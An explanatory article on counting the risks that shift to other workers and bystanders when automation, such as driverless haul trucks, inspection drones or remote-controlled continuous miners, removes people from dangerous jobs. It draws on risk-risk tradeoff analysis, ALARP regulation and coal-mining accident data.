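# Counting the risks that move elsewhere when AI removes people from dangerous work

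## What does it mean for risk to move when people leave a dangerous job?

Automation often takes people out of dangerous places, such as mine trucks, aircraft and ships. The same change can increase the danger to someone else, such as the mechanic who services the machine or a family living under the flight path. A full count includes both the danger that a measure is meant to reduce, which risk analysts call the target risk, and any danger that it creates or increases, which they call a countervailing risk.

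One example comes from an open-pit mine in Western Australia. On a night shift in August 2014, a controller sent a driverless haul truck on a turning loop towards an excavator. The loop was in the control system, but nobody had marked the intersection on the ground. A driver was approaching from the other direction in a water cart, which wets the roads. The driver recognised the truck's path late and tried to get clear, but the truck was travelling at about 40 km/h and could not stop in time to avoid a collision. According to WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, the water-cart driver suffered minor injuries. The truck, which had no one in it, was significantly damaged.

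Taking the driver out of the truck protected that driver completely. Water-cart drivers, mechanics and controllers kept working around the truck, and whether they are safer than before is a separate question.

### Hazard, exposure, risk and baseline

In *ALARP "at a glance"*, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), defines a hazard as something that can cause adverse effects, such as water on a staircase. A moving haul truck and an unsupported roof are both hazards. Exposure is how many people are within reach of the hazard, and for how long.

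Risk, in the standard sense used in many disciplines, is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity, which is often measured in deaths. This is an expected value, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five technical meanings in wide use. An accident that would kill two people and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a given year carries a risk of 0.002 expected deaths a year. A safeguard is anything that prevents an accident or limits its harm, such as brakes or a person who notices that the brakes smell wrong.

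Comparisons also need a baseline, meaning the way of doing the work that the automated version replaces or competes with. A driverless fleet looks better beside an old crewed fleet than beside a crewed fleet with modern collision alarms. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, HSE's guidance for inspectors of hazardous sites, asks for every option for controlling a hazard to be compared with the same baseline.

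With a baseline in hand it is easier to see what "risk moving" can mean, because the phrase is a loose one. Risk is not a fixed stock that has to end up somewhere. When the driver leaves the cab, the driver's own risk of dying in it ends, and nothing hands it on to the water-cart driver. What can happen is that the water-cart driver's risk goes up for a related reason, say because the truck now turns at places that exist only in software. Nor does every danger left behind count as moved. Water carts shared the road with crewed trucks too, and crewed trucks also hit things. Only the difference from the baseline counts:

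change in total risk = the sum, over every group of people, of (risk after − risk before)

The driver's term in that sum is negative and often large. Removal lowers the expected number of deaths as long as the increases for other people add up to less than the decreases. (Analysts sort the increases into four kinds, offset, transfer, substitution and transformation, by whether the harm and the people affected stay the same.)

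### The case for taking people out

The case for taking people out of dangerous work is strong for many jobs. On 6 July 2026, an American miner died when the haul truck he was operating collided with another one. *July 6, 2026 Fatality* (2026), an alert from the US Mine Safety and Health Administration, lists it as the sixteenth mining death of the year and the fourth in the "powered haulage" class. If both trucks had been driverless, the collision could not have killed a driver, even if the software drove no better than a person.

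Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024), in *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, extend the point to other machines. Taking the operator off a drill rig ends that person's exposure to its dust and vibration. Automating an underground longwall, where a machine cuts coal along a wide face, could take miners away from rock falls and methane ignitions. They also describe a driverless truck that was struck by lightning. A tyre exploded and damaged the cab, but nobody was hurt. The regulator had recorded this as a potentially serious occurrence, but Burgess-Limerick and colleagues would rather call it a serious incident that automation avoided, which seems right. Overall, they expect that more automation of mining equipment will probably improve safety and health, though it also introduces new kinds of failure.

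Eighteen days after the American death, a haul truck and a light vehicle collided before dawn at the Peak Downs coal mine in Queensland. Resources Safety & Health Queensland's *Fatal accident involving light vehicle at coal mine* (2026) reports that the passenger in the light vehicle died and its driver went to hospital, while the truck's driver was unhurt. The initial alert gives no cause, so the accident is not evidence for or against automation, but it does show who is exposed to the hazard. Taking the driver out of the truck would have protected the only person in the collision who was unhurt. The people in the light vehicle benefit from a driverless truck only if the truck and the traffic system around it avoid collisions that a driver would not have avoided. The truck's driver is protected simply by not being there, but the benefit to everyone else depends on how well the system works,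 which somebody has to measure.

### Why removing a hazard ranks above guarding against it

Safety practice has a settled order of preference for controlling hazards, called the hierarchy of controls. *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), puts eliminating the hazard first, then substituting something less harmful, then engineering controls such as machine guards, then administrative controls such as rules and training, and last personal protective equipment.

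There are two main reasons for the order. First, the top three levels work without much human interaction, as NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls* (2016) explains. A hard hat, by contrast, protects workers only when they wear it. Second, as long as a hazard exists, a chain of events that nobody thought of can set it off. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a factory that uses flammable materials can isolate every source of ignition it knows about and still have a fire, but not if it has switched to materials that do not burn.

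*Identifying Hazard Control Options* (2025) defines elimination as making sure that the hazard no longer exists. By that definition, a driverless mine truck eliminates the hazard of seat vibration, because nobody sits in the driver's seat. But the truck is still a heavy object moving around the pit, so that hazard remains, and the mine has eliminated only the driver's exposure to it.

The water-cart driver depends on controls that are lower in the hierarchy of controls. The truck's sensors and brakes are engineering controls, and the road markings and traffic rules are administrative ones. Several of the driver's protections were missing or inadequate in the 2014 collision. The intersection had no markings, the truck could not stop in time, and the water cart's display of the truck's path had not made the driver fully aware of it. The same change therefore eliminates the risk for one worker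 but leaves another relying on weaker controls. A mine operator who counts the whole change as elimination will overestimate its safety benefit.

### Where the risk can go

Once a truck has no operator, the people closest to it are the other workers exposed to its risks. They drive ordinary vehicles near it, repair it, and walk up to it when it stops. Some of this work is new, because a truck with a driver on board rarely needs a second person to climb up and recover it.

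Bystanders are further removed from the operation and do not work in it. A fenced mine has few of them, but an aircraft flies over thousands, and a ship meets fishing boats and yachts.

Remote operators are a third group. A controller in an office cannot die in a truck collision, and for most former drivers the move indoors must be a large gain. But Burgess-Limerick and colleagues include control-room workload and the risk factors for muscle and joint injuries among the problems automation can introduce. The workload also endangers other people, since a controller with too much to watch will miss things.

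Risk can also become concentrated in common-cause failures, in which one shared fault disables many machines or safeguards together. Suppose three safety valves each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is one in a billion. But if they stand in the same hall, one fire can destroy them all. Even if the chance of such a fire is only 1 in 100,000, it is ten thousand times as likely as three independent failures. Fleets can be exposed to shared faults too. The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026) reports a converted fleet of 78 driverless trucks at the Roy Hill iron ore mine in Australia. Human drivers make mostly separate mistakes, but if all 78 trucks run the same software, one fault could cause the same error in every truck on the same day. Haul trucks can at least stop when they lose their network,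 which an aircraft in flight cannot do.

### The driver as victim and as safeguard

A driver in a cab can be hurt in an accident. The driver may also protect others by spotting a worker on foot, hearing a bearing fail, or stopping because something looks odd, and may cause accidents by falling into a microsleep or missing a sign. Removing the driver ends all three effects. The net result differs between jobs, and the driver's value as a safeguard is the hardest part to estimate because accidents that a driver prevented mostly leave no record.

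WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* (May 2021) describes a near miss involving this role. Two driverless trucks stopped after a communications trailer failed. Other vehicles nearby had lost their connection, and the system was holding a safety bubble around them. Staff believed that the trucks themselves had lost connection and sent two operators to board them. When staff switched off the last of the disconnected vehicles, the bubble vanished, and the trucks sounded their horns and drove forward. They had not detected a person about to board. One operator got into a cab and took control, and the other moved out of the way as the second truck drove past.

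Both operators were there because the trucks had no drivers, so automation had created their exposure to the danger. One of them reacted quickly and reached the controls, which is the kind of safeguard a driver provides all day without any record of it. A count that includes the driver only as a life saved omits that safeguard, although a single near miss is not enough to show that drivers make mines safer.

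### One death at a time, or many at once

Regulators care about individual risk as well as expected deaths. Individual risk is the chance that a particular person comes to harm, and HSE assesses it for a hypothetical person at greatest risk. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) puts the upper limit at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for a worker, and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public who has to bear a risk in the wider interest of society. Actual rates are usually far lower, such as 1 in 14,564 in British mining and quarrying in 1999/2000.

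Societal risk concerns events that kill several people at once. Suppose two sites have 100 people each. At the first, each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of dying in a separate accident. At the second, the only danger is an explosion that would kill all 100, and it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year. Individual risk is the same at both sites, and so is the expected number of deaths, 0.01 a year. But the first site would average one death a century, while the second would average one explosion every 10,000 years. HSE gives extra weight to the second pattern, partly because such events destroy public trust in the arrangements for keeping people safe.

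Automation can remove a steady run of single deaths, but it may also add a small chance of a large failure. A few years of good accident statistics provide very little evidence about the size of that chance.

### "As low as reasonably practicable"

British law requires employers to reduce risks to workers and the public to a level that is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), not to zero. The test comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. The owner of an operation weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may refuse a safety measure only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Unlike in ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a measure can cost more than it is worth in money and still be compulsory. In two clear-cut examples from HSE, spending £1 million to spare five people bruised knees is grossly disproportionate,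 but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 is not.

For the cases in between, HSE's inspectors can divide the cost of preventing one death by the official value of preventing it, about £1 million in their guidance. A measure that costs £600,000 and is expected to prevent 0.2 deaths costs £3 million per death, a factor of three. That might justify refusing the measure if the risk is very small, but not if the risk is near the upper limit of what is tolerable, where the guidance sets the threshold at ten or more. HSE also expects companies to adopt new technology unless they can show unequivocally that its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, which favours automation wherever it actually reduces risk.

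Under the same guidance, if a measure shifts risk onto other people, the company should subtract the added risk from the measure's benefit. HSE gives the example of a site that stores a dangerous substance in drums instead of one large tank. The neighbours are safer because less can be released at once, but the workers who change the drums are in more danger. However, the added risk counts "only to the extent over which the duty holder exercises control", where the duty holder is whoever has the legal responsibility.

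### Who is inside the safety case

For the most hazardous operations, regulators want a written safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It consists of a claim, an argument and evidence. For a driverless haul fleet, the claim might be that nobody on the mine's roads faces a higher risk than with crewed trucks. The argument would be that the trucks detect vehicles and stop, that every crewed vehicle has a display showing the trucks' paths, and that no road is activated in the software until someone has marked it on the ground. The evidence would be braking tests on wet and dry roads, audits of the markings, and incident records.

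If the claim were changed to "no truck driver will die in a collision," it would be true and very easy to defend, but it would be of no use to the driver of a water cart. Whoever drafts the claim has some freedom to choose which people it covers.

Regulators try to limit that freedom. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) requires a safety case from every licensed nuclear installation. In its October 2025 guide for inspectors, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, ONR expects operators to consider different groups of workers as well as the public, and to ask whether a safety measure brings new risks, for instance by activating when it should not. But an operator is responsible only for risks it can control or influence. Neighbouring sites should consider the dangers they pose to each other, but one site may not count the other's costs when weighing its own safety measures.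 ONR may consider the effect on another operator's site when it makes its own decisions.

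## How does risk-risk tradeoff analysis work?

Risk-risk tradeoff analysis compares the risk a measure is meant to reduce (the target risk) with the risks it creates or increases (the countervailing risks). It grew out of American arguments about regulating food, drugs, cars and pollution, so its standard examples are sweeteners and airbags. The method needs little change to apply to automation, because taking a driver out of a truck is also a safety measure with side effects.

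### From Lave to *Risk vs. Risk*

The economist Lester Lave set out the idea in *The Strategy of Social Regulation* (1981). One of his examples was sodium nitrite, a meat preservative that may cause cancer but prevents botulism, a rare and often fatal food poisoning. A regulator considering a ban has to compare the cancers avoided with the extra botulism. Arnold (1995) explains in *On the Relevance of Risk-Risk Analysis to Policy Evaluation* that Lave called tradeoffs like this direct. In indirect tradeoffs, a rule raises risk in other industries, which may be only remotely connected to the regulated one.

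Whipple (1985), in *Redistributing Risk*, drew attention to risk that moves from one person to another. His best example is a study by two analysts of nine systems for controlling the radioactive liquids and gases that French nuclear reactors normally release. In eight of the nine, the workers who installed or monitored the system received a larger dose of radiation than the system spared the public. In two cases the ratio was 400 to 1. Whipple wanted the workers' dose counted, but he did not conclude that the systems were a mistake, because workers and the public differ in what they know, what they agree to and what they are paid for. Automation usually works in the opposite direction, protecting workers and sometimes exposing the public, but an analysis can likewise leave out the added risk.

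Ten years later, in *Risk vs. Risk*, Graham and Wiener (1995) collected case studies from the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis and gave the method its usual name and vocabulary. They also supplied the table that most later writers use, which sorts countervailing risks by whether they involve the same harm the measure was meant to reduce and whether they fall on the same people.

| | Same people | Different people |
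|---|---|---|
| **Same harm** | **Risk offset.** Former truck drivers walk out to recover stalled driverless trucks, and a truck can run them over. | **Risk transfer.** A driverless truck hits a water cart and injures the cart's driver. |
| **Different harm** | **Risk substitution.** Former truck drivers move to a control room and develop neck and shoulder injuries. | **Risk transformation.** No seafarer can drown on a ship without a crew, but a fire that nobody fights sends toxic smoke over a harbour town. |

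The harbour fire is an invented example. The water-cart collision happened in Western Australia in 2014, and it counts as a transfer only if the risk to water-cart drivers has risen above the baseline.

The boundaries between harms depend on how finely they are described. A crushed mechanic and a driver killed in a cab belong in the same row if the harm is "death in a vehicle accident", but in separate rows if the harms are "crushing" and "collision". The populations can also overlap. Rascoff and Revesz (2002), in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, point out that the people who breathe car exhaust and the people who die in car crashes are largely the same, although the table treats them as two populations.

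The table is still useful for finding risks that nobody is responsible for. In *What's the Risk in Risk?*, a review of the book, Esty (1996) highlights Graham and Wiener's account of why regulators miss countervailing risks. Agencies have narrow remits, and no one raises a risk that falls on people outside them. The right-hand column, which in automation includes the water-cart drivers and the harbour town, is therefore the easier one to overlook.

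### The steps

Suppose a company inspects power lines by helicopter, with two people on board, and is considering small drones instead. (The company and its figures are invented.) The analyst first names the target risk, which is the death of the crew in a crash.

Next comes a list of countervailing risks. Hofstetter, Bare and colleagues (2002), in *Tools for Comparative Analysis of Alternatives*, compare a decision to a stone thrown into a pond and name ten kinds of ripple, which work well as a checklist:

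- direct effects of the measure itself
- upstream effects, such as those of making the equipment
- downstream effects, such as those of using or discarding it
- accidents
- harm to workers
- offsetting behaviour, where people take less care because they feel safer
- changes in people's disposable income
- changes in the wider economy
- depletion of natural resources
- damage to buildings and other man-made surroundings

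For the drones, the list would include the risk of one falling on people on the ground. It should also include road deaths, because small drones have a short range and the inspectors now have to drive to the lines.

An analyst could keep listing side effects indefinitely. *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (Wiener, 1998) proposes stopping at the point that minimises the combined burden of analysing side effects and of the errors that come from leaving them out. "Iatrogenic" describes harm caused by medical treatment, and Wiener's model is a doctor who considers side effects but is still willing to prescribe drugs that have them.

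The third step is to estimate each risk, and sometimes an estimate is enough to decide the question. Whipple describes a proposal by the US road-safety regulator to recall General Motors cars for a possible axle defect. Lave estimated that an owner's risk from the defect over the car's remaining life was less than a tenth of the risk of driving a few miles, so the trip to the dealer was more dangerous than the defect. The regulator eventually recalled only the cars with axles from one factory, which had a high rate of defects.

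When the estimates are closer, the analyst compares the risks on size, certainty, timing and distribution. Timing can be misleading. Whipple cites Gilbert White's research on American flood control, in which dams stopped most floods and so encouraged people to settle on the flood plains. The dams would have looked like a success after ten dry years, but when a rare large flood came, it caused more damage than floods had caused before the programme.

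### Options that lower both risks

Before accepting a tradeoff, the analyst looks for a "risk-superior" option, one that lowers both the target risk and the countervailing risk. Wiener's example is airbags. By early 1997, passenger-side airbags in the United States had saved 164 people and killed 32 children. Weaker airbags would kill fewer children but also save fewer adults. Wiener plots such choices along a curve, the "risk protection frontier", on which more protection against one risk means less against the other. A "smart" airbag that saved more adults and killed fewer children would move the whole curve outward.

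Nitrite was a similar case, in which Lave's textbook tradeoff existed mostly because there were too few options. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, describe how American regulators in 1978 kept the preservative but required less of it, combined with vitamin C or a similar compound that blocks the formation of the cancer-causing substances. The nitrite left in cured meat fell to about a fifth of its earlier level, with no loss of protection against botulism.

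Some tradeoffs exist only because people have already ruled out an alternative. In *Types of risk transformation*, Busby, Alcock and MacGillivray (2012) found that replacing one flame-retardant chemical with another exchanges one risk for another only as long as everyone stays committed to using chemicals for the job. In a mine, the conflict between truck drivers and water-cart drivers depends on both vehicles using the same road, and on the water cart having a driver. The drone company could keep its drones in sheds along the power line, so nobody has to drive them there.

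### The formula, and why activity is in it

The estimates go into the before-and-after sum, with each risk now split into four factors:

net change = sum over groups and hazards of (activity × accident rate × people exposed × chance of harm) after the change − the same sum before it

Activity is the amount of work done in a year, in hours or kilometres. The accident rate is the number of accidents per hour or kilometre. People exposed is the average number of people within reach when an accident happens. The chance of harm is the probability that each of them dies. Multiplying these four quantities gives expected deaths per year. A negative net change means fewer deaths.

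Before the change, the company's helicopter flies 1,000 hours a year and crashes once every 50,000 hours, which is 0.02 crashes a year. Each crash involves two crew members, who each have a 50% chance of dying, so the crew's risk is 0.02 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.02 deaths a year. One crash in ten also has a person underneath, again with a 50% chance of dying, which adds 0.001 deaths a year.

The drones crash far more often, once in 2,000 hours, but they are small. One crash in fifty has someone underneath, and that person has a 10% chance of dying. Over 1,000 hours of flying a year, that gives 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.001 deaths a year, the same as for the helicopter. The inspectors, working in pairs, also drive 50,000 km a year to reach the lines. With one serious crash per 10 million km and a 10% chance of death for each person in the car, driving adds another 0.001 deaths a year.

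| Expected deaths per year | Helicopter, 1,000 hours | Drones, 1,000 hours | Drones, 5,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helicopter crew | 0.020 | 0 | 0 |
| People on the ground | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Inspectors on the road | 0 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| **Total** | **0.021** | **0.002** | **0.010** |

The last column is there because the drones are cheap. A company that could afford 1,000 hours of helicopter time may well buy 5,000 hours of drone time, which would make the risk to people on the ground five times the helicopter's. Deaths per flying hour would not show this increase, because the rate is the same in both drone columns. The total still falls by about half, and the company would have to fly 10,500 drone hours a year before it lost the whole benefit.

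People often do more of something when it becomes safer or cheaper. American fuel-economy rules, an example Esty gives from Graham and Wiener's book, made cars cheaper to run, so people drove more and used up part of the saving. In coal mining, remote control of the cutting machine let mines make deeper cuts before supporting the roof.

More activity can also improve safety. Whipple quotes the lawyer Peter Huber's remark that most new products replace something instead of adding to it. A new power station takes over some of the output of older, dirtier ones, so counting only its own emissions makes it look worse than it is. The "before" sum has to include whatever the new activity replaces. If the extra drone flights replace inspections by people climbing pylons, the analyst should count the climbers' deaths in that sum.

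The analysis should also count the risks people face after they leave the dangerous job. Wiener argues that the risk to count for workers who clean up toxic waste is the difference between the risk of that job and the risk of the job they would otherwise have had. Similarly, a helicopter pilot who loses this work and takes up crop-spraying still faces risk. The table above omits that risk, so it makes the drones look safer than they are.

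The calculation also leaves out how uncertain its estimates are. Helicopter crash rates come from decades of records, but the rate for a new drone may come from a few months of trials. If the drones flew 5,000 hours a year and crashed a little more than three times as often as the company assumed, the change would cause more deaths than it prevented.

### Comparing unlike harms

The formula is simple to apply when every harm is a death. Including other harms, such as a former driver's shoulder injury or a polluted harbour, requires a common unit, and each of the usual units leaves something out.

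Counting deaths is the simplest way to compare risks, and many analysts count nothing else. This gives injuries and illness no weight. It also treats the deaths of a child and a 90-year-old as equal, which many people would defend on principle but others would not. Arnold considers the usual focus on deaths a serious weakness of risk-risk analysis.

Healthy life-years count illness and injury as well as death. Someone who dies at 40 and would otherwise have lived in good health to 80 loses 40 healthy life-years. If the analyst rates a shoulder injury as taking away a tenth of full health, someone who lives with it for 30 years loses three. On those figures, about 13 shoulder injuries equal one death. The result depends heavily on the one-tenth rating, which is a judgement about how bad the injury is and isn't visible in a table of totals. The unit also gives an older person's death less weight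 than a younger person's.

Expressing risks in money lets analysts compare them with anything that has a price, including damaged property and the cost of the measure itself. The result then depends on the price assigned to a life. Rascoff and Revesz report that the US Environmental Protection Agency used $6.0 million in 1999 dollars, and Arnold cites work that used $5 million. A single price doesn't show whether the person at risk agreed to the risk or was paid for it. Choosing a unit doesn't settle whether a bystander's risk should count for more than a worker's, which is a question of fairness.

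One attempt to convert costs back into deaths went badly. Richer people tend to live longer, so some economists argued that an expensive rule kills some people by making them poorer. Weighing those deaths against the ones the rule prevents is a form of risk-risk analysis called health-health analysis. In 1992 the White House budget office applied it to proposed limits on hundreds of air contaminants in American workplaces. The limits would have prevented 8 to 13 deaths a year at a cost of $163 million. The office assumed that every $7.5 million of cost would cause one death, calculated that the rule would cause about 22 deaths a year, and suspended its review.

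Arnold lists other estimates of the cost that leads to one death, from $1.9 million to $33.2 million, and reports that the economist Kip Viscusi's own research put it at about $30 million to $70 million. With Viscusi's figures, the rule would have caused two to five deaths but saved more lives than that, so the verdict depended on a number nobody knew to within a factor of ten. The office backed down after an outcry in Congress. Graham and Wiener also had doubts about this branch, and wanted to keep it separate from risk tradeoffs because any spending, not just spending on safety, can make people poorer. If the argument were sound, it would also apply to automation, and the analyst would have to count the harm to the health of drivers who lost their jobs.

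### Side harms without side benefits

Rascoff and Revesz object that, in practice, analysts using the method look only for countervailing risks. Measures also have good side effects, which Rascoff and Revesz call ancillary benefits. For instance, limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust were meant to clean the air, but they also reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide in cars. An analysis that leaves out such benefits makes safety rules look worse than they are.

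They illustrate the bias with a 1999 court case about ground-level ozone. Ozone damages the lungs, but industry groups argued that it also screens out some ultraviolet light and so prevents some skin cancers and cataracts. The judge agreed that the Environmental Protection Agency could not look at "only one half of a substance's health effects" and ordered it to consider the other half. He did not address whether the agency also had to count a rule's side benefits. The agency later judged the loss of screening negligible compared with the gains from cleaner air.

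Graham and Wiener had expected the objection. They accepted that side benefits exist but thought them rarer than side harms, because organised groups lobby to shift risks onto people who have no say in the decision, and no similar force produces side benefits. Rascoff and Revesz reply that this could explain at most the right-hand column of the table, where the risk falls on different people. They add that lobby groups have good reason to prefer measures with side benefits, since the people who gain become allies. Their reply seems strong, and Graham and Wiener's argument does not show that side benefits are rare in general.

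Wiener denies that the method is hostile to regulation. He thinks safety regulation has almost certainly done more good than harm overall, and he notes that conservatives and liberals both worry about side effects, though of different policies. Lofstedt and Schlag (2016), in *Risk-risk tradeoffs*, add that Wiener and others have repeatedly called for counting side benefits, but concede that most published studies concentrate on side harms. They partly excuse this on the grounds that regulators play up the benefits of their own rules. But these opposite biases would cancel out only by chance, so it would be better to count harms and benefits in the same analysis.

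The formula is neutral because it sums over every hazard, including those that shrink. If the target is deaths in truck collisions, ending the driver's exposure to dust and vibration is a side benefit and belongs in the sum. So do any fires that the drone company prevents because its extra flights find damaged lines. With automation, the temptation may well be the opposite of the one Rascoff and Revesz describe, since a company that wants to sell or install the machines has an incentive to list the side benefits and leave out the added risks.

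### Is the method a way to delay protection?

The precautionary principle says that regulators may act against a serious danger before the evidence is complete. Critics often cite risk tradeoffs as a reason to wait. *The precautionary principle and risk-risk tradeoffs* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2008) reviews many of the cases these critics cite and concludes that only a few were real tradeoffs. In some cases, the countervailing risk never appeared. In many others, safer alternatives were already available when regulators decided.

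Graham and Wiener answered in the same journal that year. Lofstedt and Schlag report that they objected to how Hansen and colleagues had chosen and classified the cases, and argued that many tradeoffs deserved attention even on those figures. One dispute was over asbestos brake linings. Some people feared that replacing them with less effective linings would lead to more road deaths. Hansen and colleagues found too little evidence for this, and Graham and Wiener replied that Hansen's team had overlooked a federal court ruling that discussed it at length. The reply shows that the worry was serious, but it doesn't show that anyone died, because a court's discussion isn't crash data.

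Hansen and colleagues called the danger to waste clean-up workers hypothetical because there were no injury statistics. This argument is weaker, because a lack of statistics is not evidence that the work is safe. Ten years earlier, Wiener had written that some claimed tradeoffs were "no doubt exaggerated" and that each needed its own study.

Hansen and Tickner later examined 88 alleged cases of needless regulation and confirmed only four. This is good evidence that complaints of overreaction are often wrong, but it does not measure how common risk tradeoffs are, because a rule can address a real danger and still create another. Hansen and Tickner put risk tradeoffs in a separate category for that reason.

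Real tradeoffs do occur. Lofstedt and Schlag describe a case in England after the outbreak of mad cow disease. Regulators feared that reusable surgical instruments could spread the human form of the disease, so they required single-use instruments for removing tonsils. Several hundred patients had excess bleeding and one died, and the regulators reversed the decision in less than a year. Surgeons were seeing the bleeding in their patients, while the spread of infection was only a theoretical possibility. Hansen and colleagues also want regulators to assess tradeoffs before they act. A trial of the new instruments in a few hospitals might have revealed the problem before every hospital had to use them.

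## What happened when coal miners stepped back from the cutting machine?

Driverless trucks and inspection drones are too new to have decades of accident records, but coal mining has such records for an older change, the move to remote control of continuous miners. These heavy tracked machines cut coal from the seam with a rotating drum at the front and load it onto haulage vehicles with a conveyor boom at the back. American mines introduced them in the late 1940s with an operator on board. Around 1970, mines began moving the operator to the ground nearby, to control the machine from a box of levers by cable or radio. By 2005, operators controlled more than 90% of the machines in US underground coal mines this way.

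This was remote control without AI, and a person still chose every movement. The case is relevant because the operator left a dangerous seat while the machine kept working among people, and investigators recorded the deaths that followed.

### What improved, and the new hazard

Colley, Hill and colleagues reviewed those deaths for the US Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) in *Remote Control Continuous Mining Machine Crushing Accident Data Study* (2006). They list gains for operators, who breathed less dust, no longer endured the machine's intense vibration, and stood clear of the roof most likely to fall during cutting.

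But an operator on foot shares a narrow tunnel with the machine. The machine turns by running its two tracks at different speeds or in opposite directions, which swings its rear sideways. Its boom also swings. Anyone standing alongside can be crushed against the wall. Colley and colleagues found 29 deaths of this kind from 1984 to 2005, all but one in coal mines. For operators this was risk substitution, with crushing in place of roof falls. In eight of the 29 cases, though, someone other than the victim was operating the machine, so the hazard also reached other workers.

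Fourteen of the 29 died while the crew was moving the machine from one coal face to another. Colley and colleagues also examined 67 non-fatal accidents from 1999 to 2004, and 33 of them happened during such moves. The true share is probably more than half, because the accident forms for another 21 were unclear about what the crew was doing.

Moving the machine is dangerous mainly because somebody has to keep its trailing power cable out of the way. In June 1999 an operator bent down to shift some slack cable and accidentally hit the levers on his control box. The machine pinned him against the wall and injured his shoulder and ribs. He could have switched it off first, since moving the cable by hand doesn't require a running machine. Colley and colleagues think that crews left the power on to work faster. Inexperience in mining explains few of the deaths, since 26 of the 29 people who died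 had worked in mines for at least five years. However, 16 of those 26 had been at the mine where the accident happened for two years or less.

### More danger, or just more machines?

Seventeen of the deaths came in the 16 years from 1984 to 1999, and 12 in the five years from 2000 to 2004. The rate rose from about 1.1 deaths a year to 2.4, which Colley and colleagues describe as an increasing trend.

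Remote control was spreading over the same period, so deaths would have risen even if each machine had stayed equally dangerous. MSHA never tracked how many remote-controlled machines were in use, but a count in April 2005 found 936. If the number was about the same throughout 2000–2004, there was one death a year for every 390 machines. The earlier period would have had the same rate if mines had used about 410 machines on average. That seems plausible for a technology that was still replacing the onboard seat, so the figures are not good evidence that the machines became more dangerous. Even so, the machines were still killing two or three people a year after two decades of experience.

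### Cutting deeper

Remote control also changed how mines cut coal. Since 1969, American law has prohibited anyone from working under unsupported roof, and crews support the roof by fixing long bolts into the rock. With an operator on board, the machine could advance only until the seat reached the last row of bolts, which limited each cut to about 6 metres. The machine then had to back out so a crew could bolt the newly exposed roof. An operator with a remote control could stay under bolted roof and send the machine further in.

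*Ground Control Safety Analysis of Extended Cut Mining*, by Bauer, Pappas and Listak of the US Bureau of Mines, traces some of the earliest of these "extended cuts" to the mid-1970s, when two companies in Kentucky and Virginia cut to about 9 metres. By 1991 regulators had approved depths of up to 15 metres. The number of mines with an approval grew from 59 in 1985 to 316 in 1991, while the total number of underground coal mines fell by about a third.

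Mines made deeper cuts to increase output. A machine that cuts deeper spends less time moving between faces, and one estimate put the production gain at 4% for 9-metre cuts and 10% for 18-metre cuts. But a deeper cut exposes more bare roof, and for longer, and the miners' union worried that more of it would fall. In effect, mines gave up part of the safety gain from remote control to produce more coal.

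The roof-fall studies don't account for the crushing deaths that extended cuts may have prevented. Nearly half of the crushing deaths happened during moves, and cuts that are twice as deep need roughly half as many moves for the same amount of coal.

### Did more roof fall on people?

Bauer and colleagues reviewed all 74 roof-fall deaths in American underground coal mines (excluding anthracite) from 1988 to 1992 and attributed 17 of them to extended cuts. In 11 of the 17, the crew was cutting deeper than regulators had approved. The falls in extended cuts averaged 108 square metres, against 39 for the others. One collapse of about 1,000 square metres in Kentucky accounts for most of that difference, and without it the average for extended cuts drops to about 49.

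In a later comparison, *Deep Cut*, Bauer and Bise (1999) found that extended cuts contributed to 24.5% of the 106 roof-fall deaths from 1988 to 1996, when an average of 23.2% of mines had approval to make them. In 1995 nearly half of mines had approval, but extended cuts were involved in only 37% of the deaths. The rate of reported roof-fall accidents per hour worked underground was almost identical, at 4.76 in mines with approval and 4.81 in mines without. They concluded that extended cuts were no more hazardous to miners than ordinary ones.

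The evidence supports a weaker conclusion. Mines with approval didn't necessarily make every cut an extended one, so extended cuts may have made up much less than 23% of all cuts. In that case, their 24.5% share of the deaths would be a poor result. But mines with approval may also have been larger. The mines where people died in extended cuts employed an average of 71 people underground, compared with 45 at the mines with other roof-fall deaths. If mines with approval employed well over 23% of all miners, extended cuts would look safer than the comparison suggests. The hourly accident rates account for mine size but not for how many of the cuts were extended.

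Machine operators and their helpers made up 46% of the people killed by roof falls in extended cuts and only 15% in ordinary cuts. These are shares of the victims, so they don't support Bauer and Bise's interpretation that the chance of dying differed threefold. They do show that roof falls were still killing the people remote control was meant to keep away from bad roof. One possible reason is that an operator at the back of a 12-metre cut walks forward to see the roof and coal face better. In extended cuts, 61% of the victims had gone beyond the last permanent supports, compared with 34% in ordinary cuts.

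These deaths have not stopped. On 6 September 2024, falling rock killed an operator working under unsupported roof. According to MSHA's *Extended Cuts with Continuous Mining Machines*, he was repositioning the machine after taking an extended cut through an intersection.

### Peltzman and the idea of offsetting behaviour

The economist Sam Peltzman made a well-known argument about this kind of response in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). If a car protects its driver better in a crash, the driver has less reason to be careful. Peltzman studied American rules requiring seat belts and other safety equipment, and concluded that riskier driving had cancelled almost all of their benefit. Some of the added risk fell on pedestrians, whom the belts did not protect.

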